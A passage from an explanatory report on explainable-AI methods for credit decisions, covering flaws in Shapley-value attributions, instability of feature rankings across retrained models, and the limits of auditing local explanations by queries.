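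The paper's smallest example is the Boolean function $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (\neg x_1 \wedge x_3)$, which outputs $x_2$ if $x_1$ is 1 and $x_3$ if $x_1$ is 0. As a lending rule, it could require a verified income from employed applicants and a guarantor from everyone else. Suppose the lender refuses someone who is employed, has no verified income and has a guarantor. The first two facts are enough to ensure the refusal, and no other minimal set of facts is, so the guarantor is irrelevant. The rule never considers guarantors for employed applicants.

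If all eight combinations of features are equally common, the guarantor still gets a Shapley value of +1/8, whether interventional or observational. When nothing else is known about the applicant, learning that they have a guarantor raises the average approval rate from 1/2 to 3/4, because they might be unemployed. The Shapley value includes that gain even though this applicant has a job.

A relevant feature can also have an attribution of zero. Suppose a model approves an applicant who is employed and has a verified income and a guarantor. Employment is relevant because employment and a verified income together guarantee approval, but its Shapley value is zero. When only the verified income is known, learning that the applicant is employed raises the approval rate by 1/4. When only the guarantor is known, it lowers the rate by 1/4, and the two effects cancel. If this applicant had no guarantor,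 approval would depend on employment.

If the single baseline is someone with no job, no verified income and no guarantor, Baseline Shapley gives the refused applicant's employment −1/2 and the guarantor +1/2. The lack of a verified income gets zero because the baseline has no verified income either, even though this lack and the job together caused the refusal.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score. The function has four features and outputs 1 only if the first is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four are 0, the output is 0. It would stay 0 whatever the first feature's value, because the other three are all 0, so the first feature is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is +0.172, while each of the others has a value of −0.120.

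Marques-Silva and Huang reject the defense that the signs make sense, because the first feature plays no part in either producing or changing the output. The defense is that a value of 0 for this feature favors an output of 1, so its positive score doesn't count it as a cause of the actual output of 0. Marques-Silva and Huang also found functions in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign. Their objection is strongest against people who rank features by the size of the score and ignore the sign, as many summaries of SHAP values do.

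In a check of all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, 99.7 percent had at least one input for which an irrelevant feature received a nonzero score. In 61.7 percent, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input, and in 1.9 percent an irrelevant feature ranked first. A function counts toward these percentages even if only one of its 16 inputs shows the problem. Across the roughly 1.05 million combinations of function and input, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in at most 10 percent and ranks first in 0.16 percent. The percentages also give every possible function equal weight, although real models would not be equally likely to compute each one.

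Another problem is that the standard software only estimates the Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva trained decision trees on six small data sets and compared the software's ranking of the features with the ranking given by the exact values. The two rankings agreed completely for only 113 of 3,200 inputs.

Relevance is about whether a feature helps to guarantee this decision, while a Shapley value measures how much the feature contributes on average compared with a population. The guarantor's +1/8 is a correct measure of that average contribution, so the paper's conclusion that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" as explanations is too broad. The paper does refute a claim made by advocates of Shapley values, that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. The dummy axiom ensures this only for features that the model never uses for anyone.

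*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers several expected objections. One is that relevance might depend on how "minimal" is defined, since explanations with the fewest possible features could differ from explanations that merely contain nothing superfluous. The paper responds that most of its examples have only one explanation, so both definitions give the same result. It adds that the scores also disagree with adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that change the decision.

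### A different value function

The same researchers later became less critical of Shapley values themselves. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) attribute the problem entirely to the value function and propose a new one, which equals 1 if the known features guarantee the decision and 0 otherwise. The repaired score is the Shapley value of this new function. For numerical outputs, the user chooses a tolerance within which two outputs count as the same.

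For the two loan applicants, the ordinary and repaired scores are as follows.

| Applicant | Score | Employment | Verified income | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: job, no verified income, guarantor | Ordinary | −1/4 | −3/8 | +1/8 |
| Refused: job, no verified income, guarantor | Repaired | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Approved: job, verified income, guarantor | Ordinary | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Approved: job, verified income, guarantor | Repaired | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

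Létoffé and colleagues proved that a repaired score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. An auditor can therefore conclude from a zero that changing that feature alone, to any possible value, would leave this decision unchanged. A zero from ordinary Shapley values does not justify that conclusion. The model may still use the feature for other people. The guarantor gets zero for the refused applicant, but the rule uses it for everyone without a job.

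A positive repaired score is less informative. It doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect, because repaired scores are never negative. It also doesn't show that changing the feature alone would change the decision. For example, employment gets a score of 1/6 for the approved applicant, who would still get the loan without a job because of the guarantor.

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to these scores, which always add up to 1 rather than to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. Since the scores have no sign, an applicant still can't learn from them which way to change a feature. The scores also depend on which inputs count as possible. A guarantee that covers every combination of values also covers people who could not exist, so a feature may count as relevant only because of them.

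The other drawback of the repaired scores is that they can be hard to compute. In their 2023 paper, Huang and Marques-Silva had doubted that a repair could be computed quickly. For one family of Boolean circuits, ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, which means that no fast general method is known and most experts believe none exists. Any score that is zero only for irrelevant features would show whether a feature is relevant, so computing it must be at least as hard as deciding relevance. The repaired scores are NP-hard to compute for those circuits, but easy to compute when the model is small enough to write out as a complete table.

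Létoffé and colleagues also tested a compromise that needs less computation, in which the value function is the share of possible inputs that would get the same decision. On six small decision trees with more than two possible outputs, the standard software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, while the modified version never did. But this function makes little difference for models with only two outputs, such as approve and refuse, and the researchers acknowledge that misleading scores remain possible.

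*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) presents the repaired scores as the replacement for ordinary SHAP scores. The lecture *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) calls rigorous explanation with SHAP or LIME "a myth". It also lists neural networks among the models for which, as of 2022, finding even one abductive explanation was too slow in practice. Computing the repaired scores requires checking many sets of features to see whether each one guarantees the prediction, so the scores are better suited to small rule-based models than to large networks.

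## Why rankings of correlated features change when a model is retrained

The results so far concern one fixed model. But lenders retrain their models, and a model retrained on the same data can be just as accurate as the old one yet rank income and debt in the opposite order.

### Equally good models

Different formulas can make identical predictions for every real case and still get different interventional attributions, as in the example of the two matching coins. The data give no reason to prefer one of these formulas, so details such as the random seed can affect which one the model learns. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) uses two perfectly correlated features as its simplest example of competing models.

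The statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to this in 2001, and researchers now call it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) defines the set of equally good models, following Fisher, Rudin and Dominici. If $L(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$ and $f^*$ is the best model in a class $\mathcal{F}$, the set is

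$$R_\varepsilon = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon\}.$$

The analyst chooses $\varepsilon$, the largest loss in accuracy at which a model still counts as "equally good". According to *VAR* (2025), noisy data enlarge the set of equally good models, and finite data guarantee that several models will look equally good. The number of retrained models in the set also depends on what varies between runs. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that changing a network's initial weights often made accuracy vary more than shuffling the data did, so fewer models qualified.

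Weight can move between features that are correlated but not identical. In a linear model with two standardized features of correlation $\rho$, the amount that can move for a given loss of accuracy is proportional to $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$. This amount is 3.2 times as large at a correlation of 0.9 as at zero, and 10 times as large at 0.99.

Equally good models can rely on different features, which matters to an auditor. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models with identical predictions, one influenced by gender and the other relying on variables such as income and tax history. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved that two classifiers can give everyone the same label but have completely different gradients everywhere except near the decision boundary. When they trained networks on German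 credit data, models of similar accuracy shared an average of fewer than two of their five most important features.

### Faithful, stable and complete

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, studied how these differences arise in one common type of model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, they proved that no ranking of the features can satisfy three requirements at once. The theorem is about a feature's overall importance in model $f$, written $\varphi_j(f)$, which is usually its average absolute SHAP value over many people. The requirements are:

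- Faithful: if $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$, the ranking puts feature $j$ above feature $k$.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model in the class.
- Complete: for any two features, the ranking puts one above the other.

"Complete" here means only that the ranking has no ties. It has nothing to do with the completeness axiom about sums.

The theorem assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, one model relies more on the first and another relies more on the second. Suppose one model relies more on income and another on the debt ratio. A complete ranking has to put one of these features first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it has to put income first for both models, so it is not faithful to the second model, which relies more on the debt ratio.

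This nearly restates the assumption, as the paper acknowledges in an appendix. It is harder to explain when models disagree, and the paper's main answer is symmetry. If swapping two features would leave the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping those inputs in any model that favors one feature produces an equally accurate model that favors the other. This argument doesn't depend on correlation, although the paper lists zero correlation as an exception. Two independent features with equal effects can also be swapped, though accurate models then can't favor one as strongly.

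Two families of methods remain. One explains each model separately, so its rankings are faithful and complete but can change with retraining. The other averages importance over many models and reports a tie when the averages match, which gives up completeness for stability. The paper describes these as the only options for methods that output a definite ranking. A fixed list that always puts income first would be both stable and complete, but the proof excludes such lists as suboptimal because they contradict half of the models when features are interchangeable.

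The same proof works for a single applicant's attribution if two models rank that applicant's features differently. The paper also argues that individual rankings are, on average, at least as unstable as overall ones, but this doesn't always hold. Suppose every model relies mostly on income for half the applicants and mostly on debt for the other half. The two features are then nearly tied overall and may swap places after retraining, while every individual ranking stays the same.

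### How unevenly a model divides the credit

Gradient boosting builds a model from many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. If the first tree splits on income, it removes part of the signal that income shares with the debt ratio. Caraker and colleagues argue that this gives income a slight advantage, which grows as trees are added. In their experiments on simulated data, a single model with about 15,000 trees gave the least reproducible rankings of the methods they compared.

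*The Attribution Impossibility* quantifies the advantage of being chosen first. In a model with $T$ trees, the feature chosen first gets $T/(2-\rho^2)$ splits, and a feature whose correlation with it is $\rho$ gets $(1-\rho^2)T/(2-\rho^2)$. With 100 trees and a correlation of 0.9, the first feature gets about 84 splits and the other gets about 16. If importance is proportional to the number of splits, the first feature appears about 5.3 times as important as the other.

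| Model | Ratio of importance | At a correlation of 0.9 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | $1/(1-\rho^2)$ | 5.3 | The first feature captures the whole shared signal |
| Lasso | infinite | infinite | Exactly one of the correlated features survives |
| Random forest | $1 + O(1/\sqrt{T})$ | near 1 with many trees | Trees choose features independently |

It is a strong assumption that a lasso keeps only one of two correlated features, since it can keep both if each adds information. For a random forest, suppose each of 100 trees uses one of two correlated features, chosen at random. A typical result is 55 to 45, a ratio of 1.2. With 10,000 trees, it is about 5,050 to 4,950, a ratio of 1.02. The features then look almost equally important, as they should, but chance still determines which one ranks first.

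The figure for boosted trees is too high. At a correlation of 0.9, the measured ratio of splits was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. For trees with a single split, the paper corrects the formula by multiplying $\rho^2$ by $2/\pi$, the share of a normally distributed feature's variance that one split can capture. The corrected ratio is 2.1, close to the measured 2.0. The correction doesn't work for the deepest trees, whose ratio was already 2.2 at a correlation of 0.3.

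Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads checked 305 theorems and lemmas with the proof checker Lean, using 16 axioms. The impossibility theorem needs none of these axioms, only the assumption that models disagree. The boosting ratio needs nine, including the split counts. Lean therefore confirms that the ratio follows from the split counts, but not that boosting produces those counts. The assumption that importance is proportional to splits is also approximate. On breast cancer data, importance per split varied between features by about 35 percent of its mean for single-split trees and 66 percent for deeper ones. The random forest bound is an informal argument that Lean did not check.

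Writing the proofs in Lean also exposed two contradictions in the original axioms. One axiom required every collection of models to favor each feature equally often, which is impossible if all the models are the same.

### How often rankings change

To find out how common the problem is, the researchers trained 20 boosted-tree models, with different random seeds, on each of 77 public data sets. They then looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. A pair's flip rate is the share of models that rank the two features in the opposite order from the majority. The researchers called a data set unstable if any pair had a flip rate above 10 percent, which means that at least 3 of the 20 models reversed the majority's order.

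By this measure, 52 of the 77 data sets, or 68 percent, were unstable. These included 12 of the 34 data sets with fewer than 20 features and 40 of the other 43. The introduction to *The Attribution Impossibility* presents the 68 percent as the share of data sets in which the most important feature changes. The survey did not measure this, because the unstable pair could be near the bottom of the ranking.

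The paper calls 68 percent a conservative lower bound because the test has low power. If each retrained model has a 10 percent chance of reversing a pair's usual order, the survey flags that pair only 32 percent of the time. If the chance is 15 percent, the survey flags the pair about 60 percent of the time.

But the survey can also overcount unstable data sets. A pair with a true rate of 5 percent has a 7.5 percent chance of being flagged, and one flagged pair makes a data set count as unstable. With 30 such pairs, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 90 percent if the pairs were independent. This may partly explain why nearly all the larger data sets counted as unstable, so it is unclear whether the true share is above or below 68 percent.

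In the breast cancer data, two measurements of cell nuclei, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and their order in the ranking flipped in 48 percent of comparisons across 50 models. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 flipped only 2 percent of the time because one feature was clearly more important.

It is less clear how far apart two features' true coefficients must be for their order to be stable. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the order flipped 40 percent of the time when the coefficients differed by 0.5. In another with the same correlation, it never flipped when they differed by 0.2 or more. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

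Retraining alone doesn't always change a ranking. Without random sampling of rows and columns, all 50 seeds produced the same ranking. Changing the data made the rankings unstable again. Rankings were less stable for neural networks, where 87 percent of feature pairs switched order more than 10 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for boosted trees. Randomness in computing the attributions explained little of the instability.

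### Credit models and fairness audits

The paper opens with a hypothetical lender whose model uses income and the ratio of debt to income. In this example, SHAP could rank income as the main factor in about half of 20 retrained models and the debt ratio in the other half. In the paper's simulation of credit data, where the two features had a correlation of 0.99, their order flipped 8 percent of the time.

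Results from other credit data varied. Among 32,581 loans from LendingClub, no correlated pair was unstable. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important. In German credit data, the applicant's type of job and whether they had a telephone swapped ranks in 40 percent of comparisons.

The largest effect came from a simulation of 10,000 applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary, bonus and overtime. For 43.2 percent of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which of 25 models produced the explanation. An explanation is therefore most likely to change when the lender records nearly the same information in several forms.

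*The Attribution Impossibility* also applies the theorem to fairness audits. Suppose postcode, a proxy for ethnicity, is correlated with income and about equally useful for predicting default. An auditor flags the model if postcode ranks above income. The paper proves that an audit of one model then has about a one-in-two chance of flagging it, and that two independent audits give different results half the time.

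A flip rate of one half requires the features to be almost exactly equal in average importance. The paper's stated condition also allows a gap as large as the standard deviation between models, for which its formula gives a flip rate of only 16 percent. Switching to observational values would not help if the two features had equal effects and symmetric causal roles.

The two audits in the theorem also examine different models. If both auditors examine the lender's deployed model with the same method, they get the same ranking, apart from any randomness in the computation. If they examine retrained versions, one may find that postcode matters more than income and the other the reverse, and both can be right. The paper concludes that the result depends on the seed and not on the model's reliance on the protected attribute, but the seed can change that reliance, and an audit of a particular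 model should detect the change.

### Averaging over retrained models

The proposed remedy is DASH, which stands for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP. In its simplest form, an analyst trains $M$ models independently and averages their importance scores. Suppose two features differ in importance by $\Delta$ on average, and this difference varies between models with standard deviation $\sigma$. The averaged scores then put the less important feature first with a probability of about

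$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{M}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Getting this below 5 percent takes about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models. If the difference is 0.15 standard deviations, as the paper estimates for the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, that is about 120 models.

In the experiment on this pair, the flip rate was 45 percent with one model and 30 percent with averages of 25. It was zero with averages of 50, but this doesn't show that the ranking had become stable, because the researchers had trained only 50 models. Every average of 50 used the same models and had to give the same ranking.

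Averaging rarely gives two interchangeable features exactly equal scores, because that requires each to be favored equally often in a finite sample of models. The analyst therefore has to declare a tie when a statistical test finds no clear difference. Adding more models may later reveal a difference, as it did for perimeter and area, whose averages over 50 models were 0.940 and 0.901.

Caraker and colleagues tested a fuller version that trains 200 models with varied settings and keeps those close to the best in accuracy. From these it selects up to 30 that rely on different features, averages their SHAP values, and reports which features vary most between models. On the breast cancer data, the average correlation between rankings from repeated runs was 0.38 for the single best model, 0.86 with averaging over random seeds, and 0.93 with the full method. On simulated linear data with a correlation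 of 0.9 between features, both averaging methods reached about 0.98, compared with 0.96 for a single model. Most of the benefit therefore comes from averaging independently trained models, and it can be small when the rankings are already fairly stable.

The gains are less complete when features interact. On simulated nonlinear data with the same correlation, the full method raised the figure from 0.81 to 0.89. Different models may learn different interactions, so their average can mix different explanations of the data.

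Averaging also does not remove the uncertainty from using a single data set. In an experiment that varied both the data and the models' random seeds, the data sample accounted for 74 percent of the variation that remained after averaging, and model selection accounted for 16 percent. The tests on real data kept the data split fixed, so their high scores do not show that another sample of patients or applicants would give the same ranking.

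### Explaining the model that made the decision

Suppose half of the equally good models use only income and the other half use only the debt ratio. Averaging their attributions gives both features equal importance. If a model that uses only income refused an applicant, the average wrongly attributes part of that decision to the debt ratio. The applicant might then pay off debts without changing the model's estimate.

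Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that averaging changes "what is being explained", and that if a model uses only one of two correlated features, an attribution that credits only that feature is legitimate. Yet *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends using the average in notices to refused applicants and describing income and the debt ratio as joint main factors. This could conflict with US credit rules. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) quotes the requirement to disclose "the actual reasons for denial". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds that, for credit scoring systems, the reasons must relate only to "factors actually scored". A lender whose model never used the debt ratio could not properly give it as a reason.

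A lender could avoid this mismatch by basing each decision on the average of the models' outputs. Because SHAP values are linear in the model, averaging them across the models then gives the SHAP values of the averaged model, provided the reference distribution is the same. This works only with signed values. If the analyst averages absolute values, as in the simplest form of DASH, positive and negative contributions from different models no longer cancel.

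Black and colleagues propose a similar approach, the selective ensemble, which combines several networks trained from different random starting points. It returns the label that most of the networks predict if that majority is statistically significant, and otherwise abstains. Ensembles of ten networks abstained on 1 to 5 percent of cases in most tests and never gave conflicting labels when they did not abstain. Ensembling also roughly doubled the agreement between attributions on key measures. A lender would still need another way, such as human review, to decide the cases on which the ensemble abstains.

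Instability across retraining is therefore not an error in the attribution of a fixed model, but it is a problem for anyone who uses one model's attribution to describe the data or the training procedure, for example to claim that income predicts default better than debt does. According to *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), Breiman cited the existence of many good models as a reason not to draw such conclusions from one of them.

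Experiments with small decision trees support this warning. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the feature ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from the best 10,000. The rank correlation reached 0.7 for only five data sets, compared with 17 when the best 100 trees were used instead of one. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) found that adding, removing or changing a few examples left the set of good models largely the same. Individual models in the set may be more sensitive to such changes.

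Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed reporting the range of a feature's importance across the set of good models, which is often more useful to an auditor than the average. In a set of lending models, for example, postcode can have the same average importance whether every model uses it moderately or half use it heavily and the rest ignore it. In the second case, the lender could have chosen an equally accurate model that does not use postcode.

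## How much an outside auditor can verify by queries

Reporting that range requires the lender's data and many retrained models. An outside auditor often has only a list of past applicants and the lender's decisions and explanations for them. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked how many applicants' cases an auditor needs just to check that the explanations match the model.

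### Checking an explanation against other decisions

They treat a local explanation of the decision on applicant $x$ as a pair $(R_x, g_x)$, where $R_x$ is a region of the input space around $x$ and $g_x$ is a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions in that region. For example, a lender might explain a refusal by saying it refuses people who earn under $35,000 and owe more than $20,000. The region contains everyone who meets both conditions, and the rule is "refuse". Explanations of this form are called anchors. LIME and gradients fit the definition less directly, as linear rules that hold in a small ball around the applicant.

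The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

$$L(x) = \Pr\bigl[g_x(X) \ne f(X) \mid X \in R_x\bigr].$$

The auditor chooses a threshold $\gamma$, say 20 percent, and tries to estimate the explainability loss, which is the share of applicants whose explanations are at least that bad:

$$L_\gamma = \Pr_x\bigl[L(x) \ge \gamma\bigr].$$

The locality $\lambda$ is the share of the population that falls in the smallest region. A low explainability loss is only a minimum requirement, since a region that contains only the applicant has zero loss but adds no information beyond the decision.

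In this framework, the auditor receives a random sample of applicants and cannot run the model on anyone else. To test the rule for one applicant, the auditor therefore needs other applicants in the sample who fall in the same region.

### Why small regions defeat the auditor

Suppose the sample contains one applicant from each region, and the rule is wrong for 10 percent of them. Two different lenders could produce this result. The first gives everyone an explanation that is wrong for 10 percent of its region. The second gives nine applicants in ten a perfect explanation and the tenth a completely wrong one. With a threshold of 20 percent, the explainability loss is zero for the first lender and 10 percent for the second, but the auditor sees the same data from both.

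Two applicants per region would be enough to distinguish these lenders, because the rule would be wrong for both applicants 1 percent of the time with the first lender and 10 percent of the time with the second. But Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct other pairs of lenders that also match on this figure and on the corresponding figures for larger groups. If the auditor wants an answer to within 1 percentage point, their construction gives one lender with an explainability loss of 50 percent and another with about 54 percent. An auditor who has seen fewer than 24 applicants in every region learns nothing about which lender it is auditing.

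This leads to their lower bound. Let $\epsilon_1$ be the relative error that the auditor accepts in the threshold, $\epsilon_2$ the error it accepts in the estimated share, and $\epsilon$ the larger of the two, with both below 1/48. For every auditor and almost any population with a continuous feature, there is a model and a set of anchors with locality $\lambda$ for which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the sample size $n$ satisfies

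$$n \le \frac{1}{2592\,\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-8\epsilon}}.$$

The proof assumes that $\lambda$ is below $\epsilon_2^2$, but one step needs it to be below about $\epsilon_2^2/12$. This stricter bound still holds in the cases that follow.

Suppose an applicant's features are independent, and each region restricts every feature to a range that contains half of all applicants. With $d$ features, the region then contains a share of $2^{-d}$. For a tolerance of 0.01, the bound gives these sample sizes:

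| Features | Share of applicants in a region | Others expected in a region, per million applicants | Sample size at which the auditor can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in a million | 1 | 13,000 |
| 30 | 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 7.8 million |
| 40 | 1 in a trillion | 0.000001 | 4.6 billion |
| 50 | 1 in a quadrillion | 0.000000001 | 2.7 trillion |

Each additional feature multiplies the bound by about 1.9.

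Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give an auditing method that works if the sample is large enough. It sets some applicants aside and tests their explanations on the others who fall in the same regions. Apart from logarithmic factors, the sample it needs is of order

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}.$$

The two bounds are far apart. With 20 features, a threshold of 20 percent and the constants from the proofs, 13,000 applicants may be too few and 35 trillion are enough for a two-in-three chance of success. But both bounds grow roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, so the size of the regions matters most.

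Auditing is feasible when regions are large. If every region contains at least a tenth of all applicants, about 117,000 cases are enough to estimate the explainability loss to within 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, provided the auditor accepts either classification for explanations with a local loss between 10 and 30 percent.

Whether real explanations cover regions large enough to audit depends on the method. An anchor that restricts only three features, with each restriction met by half of the applicants, covers an eighth of the population however many other features there are. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors can be auditable for small tables of data.

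They are more pessimistic about linear rules. In their example, the population lies on three concentric spheres very close together, and the model gives the middle sphere a different decision from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear rule in a ball either errs on at least a sixth of the ball's population or covers at most a share $3^{1-d}$ of the whole population, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that share is less than one person in a billion. The lower bound covers constant rules in rectangular regions, so it does not apply directly to this example, but an auditor would still have almost no chance of finding a second person in a ball that small. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) studies a related learning problem and further supports the conclusion that auditing small regions takes many queries.

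The difficulty comes from relying on a random sample. An auditor who can choose the inputs and generate realistic applicants inside a region needs only about 185 queries, regardless of the region's size, to estimate an anchor's error rate to within 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence.

### What an auditor can check in a Shapley attribution

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say their framework doesn't cover Shapley values, because it is unclear what region or local rule a Shapley attribution corresponds to. Their bounds therefore don't show whether an auditor can verify SHAP values.

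Completeness provides one check. In the loan example, the attributions of −7, −13 and −2 add up to −22, and the estimate is 38, so the starting estimate must be 60. If the lender compares everyone with the same reference distribution, subtracting the sum of the attributions from the estimate should give 60 for every applicant. A different result would mean that the comparison or the model had changed, or that there was a mistake. The auditor needs the estimates for this check, not only the decisions. The check cannot detect a lender that swaps the figures for debt and credit history, since the sum stays the same.

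An auditor who can query the model freely and has the lender's reference distribution can recompute the attribution. With three features and 100 reference applicants, computing the exact interventional values takes at most 701 runs of the model. With 20 features it takes about 105 million, so in practice the auditor would sample sets of features and accept some error.

If the auditor's recomputed attributions match the lender's, the lender did the arithmetic correctly, but it may still have chosen an unsuitable baseline. For instance, if the baseline has the same debt as the applicant, the auditor will also compute an attribution of zero for debt, even if debt is the main reason for the refusal.

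*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cryptographic system in which a provider commits to a model and to the settings of LIME, then proves that each explanation follows from that model and those settings, without revealing the model's weights. For neural networks with standard LIME, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. The proof prevents the provider from explaining a model other than the one it committed to, but someone still has to decide which settings, such as the width of the neighborhood, suit the question.

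A correct attribution may also reveal little about how the model treats other people. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, consider someone who knows what type of model the lender uses and has seen one prediction. They call an explanation informative if it rules out enough possible models to make the remaining set less able to fit random labels.

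By this definition, interventional SHAP values are informative for decision trees of limited depth but not for those of unlimited depth. The values depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the applicant. If the features are continuous, nobody else in a finite sample shares an exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can therefore produce the required attribution and still give the rest of the sample any combination of decisions.

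A prediction and its attributions together reveal the model's average output, which an auditor may well want to know. Günther and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that such explanations provide no tangible information about a complex model. Their definition doesn't count the average as information, since deep trees with a given average can still fit any sample. Even so, their result gives auditors a reason to ask for a limit on the model's complexity along with the explanation.

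### Explanations that save queries

Explanations can still help an auditor who trusts them and can choose the queries. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature. A model is sensitive to sex, for example, if two applicants who differ only in sex can get different decisions.

Without explanations, the auditor can query random pairs that differ only in this feature. If at least 1 percent of pairs get different decisions, 299 pairs are enough to find such a pair with 95 percent probability. Yadav and colleagues compared this method with three kinds of explanation, assuming the provider answers truthfully and the auditor knows the type of model.

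| Model | Explanation | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Closest counterfactual | 1 |
| Linear classifier | Anchor | Proportional to the number of features |
| Decision tree | Path through the tree | Proportional to the number of nodes |

A counterfactual is an altered input that gets the other decision. Suppose a linear model gives income, debt and age weights of 3, −4 and 0, with all three in standardized units. The decision boundary is flat, so the shortest path across it is at right angles, in the direction of the weights. The closest approved version of a refused applicant therefore has a higher income and a lower debt, with the changes in the ratio 3 to 4, and the same age, so an auditor can tell from this one counterfactual that the model ignores age.

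Anchors are less useful because they describe an area where the decision stays the same, and that area may be far from the decision boundary. In the worst case, an anchor covers only inputs whose decisions the auditor could already infer, so the auditor needs about as many queries to learn the model as it would without explanations. Typical anchors did better in experiments. On US census data, they more than halved the number of queries needed to estimate the model's weights to a given accuracy.

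Auditing decision trees also took far fewer queries on average than in the worst case. On credit default data, detecting that a 1,030-node tree used sex took an average of 54 queries with explanations and 905 with random testing. For a 188-node census tree, the averages were 11 and 248.

The single-query result requires the closest counterfactual, but Günther and colleagues point out that practical software usually returns only a nearby one. If that counterfactual happens to describe someone older than the applicant, an auditor using the *XAudit* method would wrongly conclude that the model uses age. Unlike a nearby counterfactual, the closest one also guarantees that no smaller change alters the decision, and Günther and colleagues proved that this guarantee makes it informative even for very complex models.

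Shapley values, which Yadav and colleagues did not test, would work about as well as counterfactuals for a linear model. One interventional attribution of the model's score shows whether a feature's weight is zero, unless the applicant's value for that feature is exactly average.

If the provider may lie, explanations may not reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. An auditor can easily check that a counterfactual gets the other decision, but for some models, checking that no closer counterfactual exists is computationally hard. Verifying an anchor's error rate to within $\Delta$ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ queries, while testing random pairs can detect a sensitivity of $\Delta$ in about $1/\Delta$ queries. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring anchors and testing random pairs when the provider is likely to lie.

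If a provider answers every audit query from a model other than the one that makes its decisions, no number of queries will expose the substitution. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) proved in *The Bouncer Problem* that a user cannot tell from a single explanation whether a remote service has given a false reason. They also found that comparing several explanations is unlikely to reveal the lie in practice.

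### Whether an explanation can show that a decision is wrong

A refused applicant may care less whether the explanation is accurate than whether the refusal is a mistake. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask when an explanation gives grounds to overturn a decision. They distinguish two kinds of mistake. A refusal is "normatively" incorrect if the applicant would have repaid. It is "epistemically" incorrect if the applicant's true chance of repayment, given the features the lender considers, is above the lender's cutoff.

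Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have raised the applicant's estimated chance of repayment. This looks like a mistake, since a larger loan should be harder to repay. If it is, at least one of the two estimates is wrong, but it may be the one for the larger loan. The refusal of the smaller loan may therefore still be justified.

Freiesleben and colleagues proved similar results for counterfactuals and anchors. Even when the applicant's intuition is correct, a conflict with the explanation shows only that the model makes an error on some input near the applicant's. For LIME, an auditor can infer such an error only if the linear approximation fits the model well enough, and the error may be an inaccurate probability that changes no decision.

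The paper has no theorem about Shapley values, but in a footnote Freiesleben and colleagues argue that one variant, counterfactual Shapley values, cannot reliably reveal even a nearby error because it depends heavily on predictions far from the applicant. The same concern applies to ordinary SHAP values. In the earlier example, the attribution at $30,000 depended on the model's output at $50,000.

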